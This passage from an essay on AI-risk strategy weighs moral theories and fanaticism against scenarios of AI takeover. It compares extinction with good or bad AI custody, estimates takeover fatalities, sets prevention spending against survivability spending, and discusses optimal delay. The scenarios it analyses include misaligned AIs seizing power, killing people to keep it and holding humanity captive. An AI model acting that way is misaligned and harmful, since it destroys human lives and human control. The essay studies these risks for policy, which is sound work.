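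Bargaining and the moral parliament limit the influence of unlikely theories much better than that of unlikely futures, because each theory's representative multiplies values by factual probabilities before bargaining begins. Suppose Heiyau is sure that suffering matters wherever it occurs and doubts only whether insects can feel. All her credence may then lie in theories that favour helping insects, which leaves no opposing theory to bargain with. Similarly, a parliament in which 90 of 100 delegates hold the total view would fight for a future of 10²⁴ lives even if its probability were one in ten billion.

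### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a drawback. In their example, someone due to die tonight holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each seems an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

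Any theory of risky choices must respond in one of three ways:

- A *reckless* theory approves of the whole series.
- A *timid* theory rejects some exchange along the way, which means that no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory approves of each exchange but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

The same structure appears in custody without absurd numbers. Certain good custody is worth 4 × 10¹³ lives on the total view. Suppose there is a series of gambles, starting from certain good custody, in which each step triples the value of success and multiplies its chance by 0.9, and failure means extinction. After 22 steps, success is worth slightly more than 10²⁴ lives and has a chance of about 10%. Someone who thinks each step is an improvement, and whose rankings are transitive, must prefer that last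 gamble to certain good custody. Someone who refuses it must say at which step tripling the value of the future stopped being worth losing a tenth of the chance of success.

Timid theories have other problems. Many of them give an additional life less weight when there are already many lives, so their rankings depend on people whom nobody's choice affects. Wilkinson calls a version of this the Egyptology objection. If badness has a limit, for example, enough suffering in ancient Egypt or in a distant galaxy could bring the world close to that limit, and the captives' suffering would then add almost nothing. Whether extinction ranks above bad custody could therefore depend on how much suffering there was in those places.

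According to Beckstead and Thomas, timidity about bad outcomes is even worse than timidity about good ones. It requires people to seek risk when the possible losses are enormous, because on this view a little more suffering hardly matters once the total is near the limit. Preventing a small credence from ranking extinction above bad custody therefore has worse implications than refusing a long shot at a vast and happy future.

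Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming expected value theory. He begins with a choice between spending $2,000 to prevent one malaria death for certain and spending it on research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. His intuition favours the malaria charity, but he argues that denying fanaticism has worse implications.

Suppose that no prize at odds of one in a million, however large, beats one good life for certain. If a large enough prize at those odds does beat some smaller sure benefit, say a hundredth of a good life, then multiplying both options by 100 reverses the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure. If no prize at those odds beats even the smallest sure benefit, there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that the tiniest benefit at the higher one beats any benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson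 finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

Wilkinson's reply to another objection is less convincing when applied to AI custody. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people live only once, so they cannot rely on long shots averaging out over many attempts. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different agents, and if all of them maximise expected value, even fanatical choices eventually produce better results overall. But if fighting fails, nobody is left to try again, so the long run would have to include other civilisations facing similar choices. Wilkinson thinks it plausible that the world contains infinitely many decision-makers, but that might not reassure a government deciding whether to risk everyone's life.

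Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by Beckstead and Thomas's argument from distant places or by a related argument from Wilkinson. The argument from distant places relies on the principle that what happens in a remote galaxy never affects the ranking of options here, and Russell shows that this principle conflicts with very modest assumptions.

In Russell's example, gamble W depends on repeated tosses of a coin. It creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if it comes on the second, eight if it comes on the third, and so on. Gambles X and Y have the same odds, but every prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. If distant events never matter, W here and W in a remote galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there. But Russell links X and Y to the tosses so that together they always produce exactly as many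 lives as two copies of W. The pair of Ws would then be better than a pair that always produces the same number of lives.

If the principle covers only gambles with finitely many possible results, the contradiction disappears, and with a few further assumptions the principle again supports fanaticism. Russell concludes that the general principles count against fanaticism, while their restricted versions count in favour of it. He also concludes that every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident of any of them.

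In one of his models, each extra happy life adds half as much utility as the one before, so happy populations can never be worth more than a fixed amount. This makes the model risk-averse about good outcomes. If including the same unaffected people in every option never changes a ranking, the risk aversion must extend to bad lives, with each one counting twice as much as the one before and no lower limit on the total. Good custody is then practically as good as human control, so no long shot is worth taking, but trillions of bad lives are an overwhelming loss. Someone could therefore reject fanaticism about the gamble and still rank extinction above custody because of a tiny credence that the lives in custody would be bad.

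Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, above any certain finite benefit. Given one further plausible assumption, a higher chance of an infinitely good outcome always wins. A government following such a theory would give up good custody whenever fighting made an infinitely good future even slightly more likely.

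*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post replying to Beckstead and Thomas, suggests that people can stop using formal decision theory where it produces paradoxes, as humans have done without it for almost all of their history. This works well for Pascal's mugging, because most people already know they want to keep the wallet. It is less useful for comparing bad AI custody with extinction, because people are likely to have strong intuitions on both sides and need some way to weigh them.

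### How the three choices come out

Good custody still outranks extinction. Both views agree on this, so cut-offs, bounds, normalising and bargaining leave the ranking unchanged. These remedies also protect it from more exotic theories. Suppose an AI civilisation would contain 10³⁰ good lives and keeping humans alive would reduce that number by a billionth. MEC would then rank extinction above good custody even if we had only about one in 25 million credence in a total view that counts those lives. This would be a clear case of fanaticism, and ignoring the most extreme one in 100,000 chance at each end of the range of outcomes is enough to prevent it.

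The ranking of bad custody against extinction can reverse, but fanaticism in the strict sense is a poor reason to reverse it. A 1% credence in the total view is not tiny, so ignoring theories below a modest credence cut-off changes nothing. A bound on value helps only if it makes almost all of the captives' descendants irrelevant. The ranking does reverse if the theories' values are scaled to equal ranges, or in a moral parliament where most delegates hold the person-affecting view. People who prefer those methods think that no theory should gain influence just because it assigns higher stakes, or find it intolerable to rank eight billion deaths as the better outcome. Both objections would apply even if credence in the total view were 20%.

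The objection is strongest against giving up good custody for the gamble, because under MEC a large enough future can outweigh even a tiny chance of victory. At 10% credence in the total view and a 10% chance of victory, the combined probability is 1%. People routinely insure against risks that small, and a rule that ignores probabilities of one in 1,000 or less leaves MEC's verdict in place. At a 1% chance of victory, the combined probability falls to one in 1,000, and the same rule reverses the verdict. If the case for fighting depends on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the galaxies, it has the same structure as the mugger's offer, and someone who would refuse the mugger has the same reason to stay in custody.

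## Should effort go to preventing takeover or to making it survivable?

The choice between surrendering to an AI and fighting it would arise only in an emergency that may never come. But governments, AI companies and donors already have to decide how to split their spending on AI risk between preventing a takeover and helping people survive one. Forethought's *Project Ideas* calls work on survival "backup plans". Even if humanity fails to align its AIs, some misaligned systems would be better than others, and researchers could work out which ones and how to make them more likely.

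### How many people would a takeover kill?

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that about half of the people alive would die in a takeover, on average. It considers three causes of death:

- AIs with full power might expand industry so fast that they wrecked the environment. The essay gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, because they cared a little or because other civilisations would pay them to. It gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because rival AIs were racing each other. That leaves people safe from this cause about 70% of the time. After some adjustments, the essay settles on a 25% chance that a large share of people die this way, including a 15% chance that everyone does.
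- AIs might actively want to kill people. The essay gives an 8% chance of many deaths from this and a 4% chance of extinction.
- Killing people might help AIs to seize power or keep it. If industrial growth has not already caused extinction, this kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51% of the population.

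The argument that humans would survive a takeover depends mostly on the AI having a slight motive to spare them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer one more galaxy to either. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, replied that he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however much that share could buy, and that people have such motives. Few humans would wipe out an alien species to gain a galaxy. The commenter thought such motives were a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Greenblatt later became slightly more pessimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to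 about 35%.

According to one reply to the essay, AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, so an AI would have to either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to hold up until they fail all at once. The reply gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Its estimate of expected deaths in a takeover is about 89% of people. That figure follows if the 63% includes no takeovers and the 8% outcomes kill half of people on average, since deaths then account for 33 of the remaining 37 points. These estimates therefore give almost no probability to custody in which nearly everyone survives.

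Greenblatt doubts that such disagreements matter much. He thinks people with typical worldviews should act about the same way whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation. Even if it killed nobody, humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse.

### One budget, two uses

Suppose there is a 20% chance of takeover, and that half of takeovers end in good custody and half in extinction. For someone who cares only about people now alive, this matches Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill half of them. Suppose also that a fixed budget can either cut the chance of takeover to 19% or raise the share of takeovers that end in good custody to 60%.

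| | No spending | Prevention | Survivability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Good custody | 10% | 9.5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 10% | 9.5% | 8% |
| Gain on the person-affecting view | – | 6 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Gain on the total view | – | about 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹¹ |

On the person-affecting view, prevention adds 0.01 × 8 × 10⁹ from human control and loses 0.005 × 4 × 10⁹ from custody that no longer happens, a net gain of 6 × 10⁷. Making takeover survivable adds 0.02 × 4 × 10⁹, or 8 × 10⁷, which is a third more. On the total view, prevention adds about 125 times as much value as survivability, because a human future is worth 250 times as much as good custody.

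The next table tests Greenblatt's remark by varying how deadly a takeover would be, assuming that the survivability budget always prevents a fifth of the deaths.

| Expected deaths in a takeover | Prevention, person-affecting view | Survivability, person-affecting view | Prevention's advantage on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁷ | 249 to 1 |
| 50% | 6 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10⁷ | 125 to 1 |
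| 90% | 7.6 × 10⁷ | 14.4 × 10⁷ | 69 to 1 |

On the total view, Greenblatt is right because no estimate of deaths comes close to changing the choice. On the person-affecting view, he is wrong about the range he names. Prevention is better only if a takeover would kill fewer than a third of people. His own estimate and the 89% in the reply are both above a third, so a presentist should spend the money on survivability under either estimate.

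The person-affecting result also depends on captives living at half the level of a good life. Below 40%, prevention is better on this view too, and some people would put custody far below that. Another commenter on the essay thought that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. Prevention would also be better, by about 35 to 1, if people lived 1,400 years under human control but not under AI custody.

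### Dividing the money

Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) with content-based matching, the whole budget goes to prevention once credence in the total view exceeds about one five-millionth of credence in the person-affecting view. This is an extreme case of overpowering, where a view with very little credence determines the choice. But the fanaticism objection is weak at ordinary credences, because the probabilities involved are not tiny. With 10% credence in the total view, there is an 8% chance that the view is true and humans stay in control, and prevention raises it to 8.1%.

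If the theories are rescaled so that their values for human control, good custody and extinction span the same range, the threshold rises to about 20%. A moral parliament with 90 person-affecting delegates and 10 total-view delegates favours making takeover survivable, unless the delegates strike a deal.

With 90% credence in the person-affecting view, proportional splitting gives 90% of the money to survivability. Nash bargaining from the worst-case point gives the same result if every pound does as much good as the last. The chance of takeover then falls only to 19.9%, while the custody share rises to 59%. By the total view's standard, this split achieves about a tenth of the possible gain.

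MEC can also recommend a split if the first pounds spent on a neglected problem do far more good than later ones, but the difference would have to be very large. On the total view, moving 1% of the budget from prevention to survivability is worthwhile only if it raises the custody share by about 12.5 percentage points, whereas the average 1% raises it by 0.1 points.

Some projects are worthwhile on both views. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts might also kill many people, for example through a pandemic, and that measures which don't stop takeover in the long run could still reduce those deaths. Better defences against pandemics would be worth having whoever ended up in control.

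### When survival would mean bad custody

If custody would be bad, spending the survivability budget subtracts 1.6 × 10¹¹ in value on the total view but adds 8 × 10⁷ on the person-affecting view. Someone with 90% credence in the person-affecting view who split the budget in proportion to their credences would spend most of it on work they think has a one in ten chance of doing enormous harm.

Usually nobody will know in advance whether custody would be good or bad. With even odds, survivability work adds 3.2 × 10¹¹ on the total view. Making custody better would do more good. If there is a 10% chance of custody, raising the probability that it is good by ten percentage points adds 4.8 × 10¹¹. *Plan B*, a talk about training language models to fail less severely, describes an interest in keeping AIs from acquiring spiteful or sadistic goals, which is work of this sort. On the person-affecting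 view, the value of this work depends on how such an AI would treat people alive today. In the running example it has no value on that view, because only the descendants live badly.

A backup plan should therefore aim for more than bare survival. Training an AI to care only that humans exist could produce bad custody, whereas an AI that cared a little about how well humans live would be an improvement under either view.

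### What prevention might cost

On the total view, prevention's most serious competitor is work to improve the future if no catastrophe happens, not work to make takeover survivable. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts custody as an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom does, but argues that reducing the chance of catastrophe shouldn't be the only priority. It divides an action's value into *existential impact*, which comes from making catastrophe less likely, and *trajectory impact*, which comes from improving the future if no catastrophe happens. Survivability work contributes to neither, because it only improves outcomes in which a catastrophe happens.

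In the running example, making a human-controlled future 1.25% better would be worth as much on the total view as cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point. Likewise, a measure that cut the chance from 20% to 19% would do more harm than good if it made the human future more than about 1.2% worse. The paper's own example is a strong world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently lowers the value of civilisation by 5%.

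Delaying AI is the form of prevention that people argue about most, and the two views split over it for the same reason as over the budget. Bostrom works out the best delay for people now alive, who run a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 40 while they wait and could live for 1,400 years after a successful launch. If p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, r the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks that chance, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

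t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)),

or no delay at all if the logarithm is not positive.

The formula also works for the total view, where the relevant risk is that humanity dies out while it waits, rather than the risk to each person. The last column below assumes that other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, that a successful launch would remove them, and that waiting has no other downside. In both columns, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

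| Chance that launching now kills everyone | Best delay, person-affecting view | Best delay, total view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

Safety work probably wouldn't advance so steadily for decades. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence that they can study directly, and to slow later. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into secret military programmes.

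Making takeover survivable further weakens the person-affecting case for waiting. Suppose the 20% is a chance of takeover, half of all people survive, and the captors give them 1,400-year lives at half the level of a good life. A takeover would then deprive present people of three quarters of what a successful launch would give them, so for them a 20% chance of takeover is equivalent to a 15% chance that everyone dies. The best delay falls from eight months to zero. On the total view, the best delay hardly changes, because good custody for 10,000 centuries is worth very little compared with human control.

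The total view supports a long delay only if a future run by AIs would be worth little. Some critics of delay call that assumption a prejudice in favour of our own species, because AIs might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. If that civilisation were 90% as valuable as a human one, the best delay at a 20% risk would fall from 29 years to about seven, and above roughly 95% there would be no reason to wait. But few people would put the expected value of a misaligned AI's civilisation close to 90%.

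In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter on Bostrom's paper compared the person-affecting stance to that of someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so, and thought it obviously should not guide society's decisions. Other commenters noted that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting years of life leaves out those wishes.

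Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the stance all things considered, but that it might deserve a caucus in a moral parliament. He added that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that governments are right to do so. The critic was objecting to a stance on which extinction would be acceptable as long as nobody now alive was made worse off.

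### Whose credences should count?

The calculations so far use one person's credences, but spending on takeover risk, delaying AI and fighting for human control affect everyone. The decision-maker's outlook could matter a great deal. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that people who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be rational for humanity as a whole. It warns that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, since those people might respond to the extra safety by launching sooner.

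Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, describe three ways to apply moral uncertainty to governments. The first reasons from each citizen's own credences in turn. The second uses whatever range of credences it is rational to have. The third treats society as a single agent and derives its credences from its members' beliefs. Barrett and Schmidt don't choose between these, and they note that nobody has settled how to combine people's beliefs or whose beliefs to include.

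Under MEC, treating society as one agent does little to protect the majority. Suppose that each of the eight billion people alive is certain of either the person-affecting or the total view, and that society's credence in a view is the share of people who hold it. With content-based matching, about 1,600 believers in the total view would be enough to put the entire budget into prevention.

Barrett and Schmidt are more interested in *public justification*, a principle from political philosophy under which a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. They count person-affecting views as reasonable because ordinary people hold them and academics take them seriously. A law can meet their standard if everyone finds it better than having no law, even if it is nobody's favourite. They argue that a law reasonable people reject may well be wrong, and that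 many moral theories object to coercion while none objects to its absence. The reason not to enforce a law gets stronger as more people reject it and as they reject it more strongly.

Although they focus on coercive laws, they think much of the argument extends to other state action. Applied to the budget, the argument favours prevention, and it doesn't need a common scale for the two views. Prevention delivers three quarters of the achievable gain on the person-affecting view, whether custody would be good or bad. Survivability delivers less than 1% of the achievable gain on the total view if custody would be good, and does harm if it would be bad. A presentist may have some complaint about prevention, but has no strong reason to reject it.

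The same test supports a short pause in AI development more readily than a long one. At a 20% risk, an eight-month pause is best for people now alive and is also an improvement on the total view. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, about half of the people now alive would die during a 29-year delay. The old and the sick would have a strong objection to a law that imposed that delay, and on the person-affecting view they would be right.

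Barrett and Schmidt don't think the principle of public justification is absolute. High moral stakes can override it, and they say this will happen systematically where people disagree about whether some group, such as animals or people in the far future, counts at all. The dispute between the total and person-affecting views is of this kind, so the principle is overridden in the cases where a presentist majority would most want its protection. A government that fought at a 10% chance of victory would be risking everyone's life against the strongest possible objection from that majority. But Barrett and Schmidt assume MEC, under which a modest credence in the total view is enough to override the objection. They leave open whether the case for public justification would be stronger under voting or bargaining between theories.
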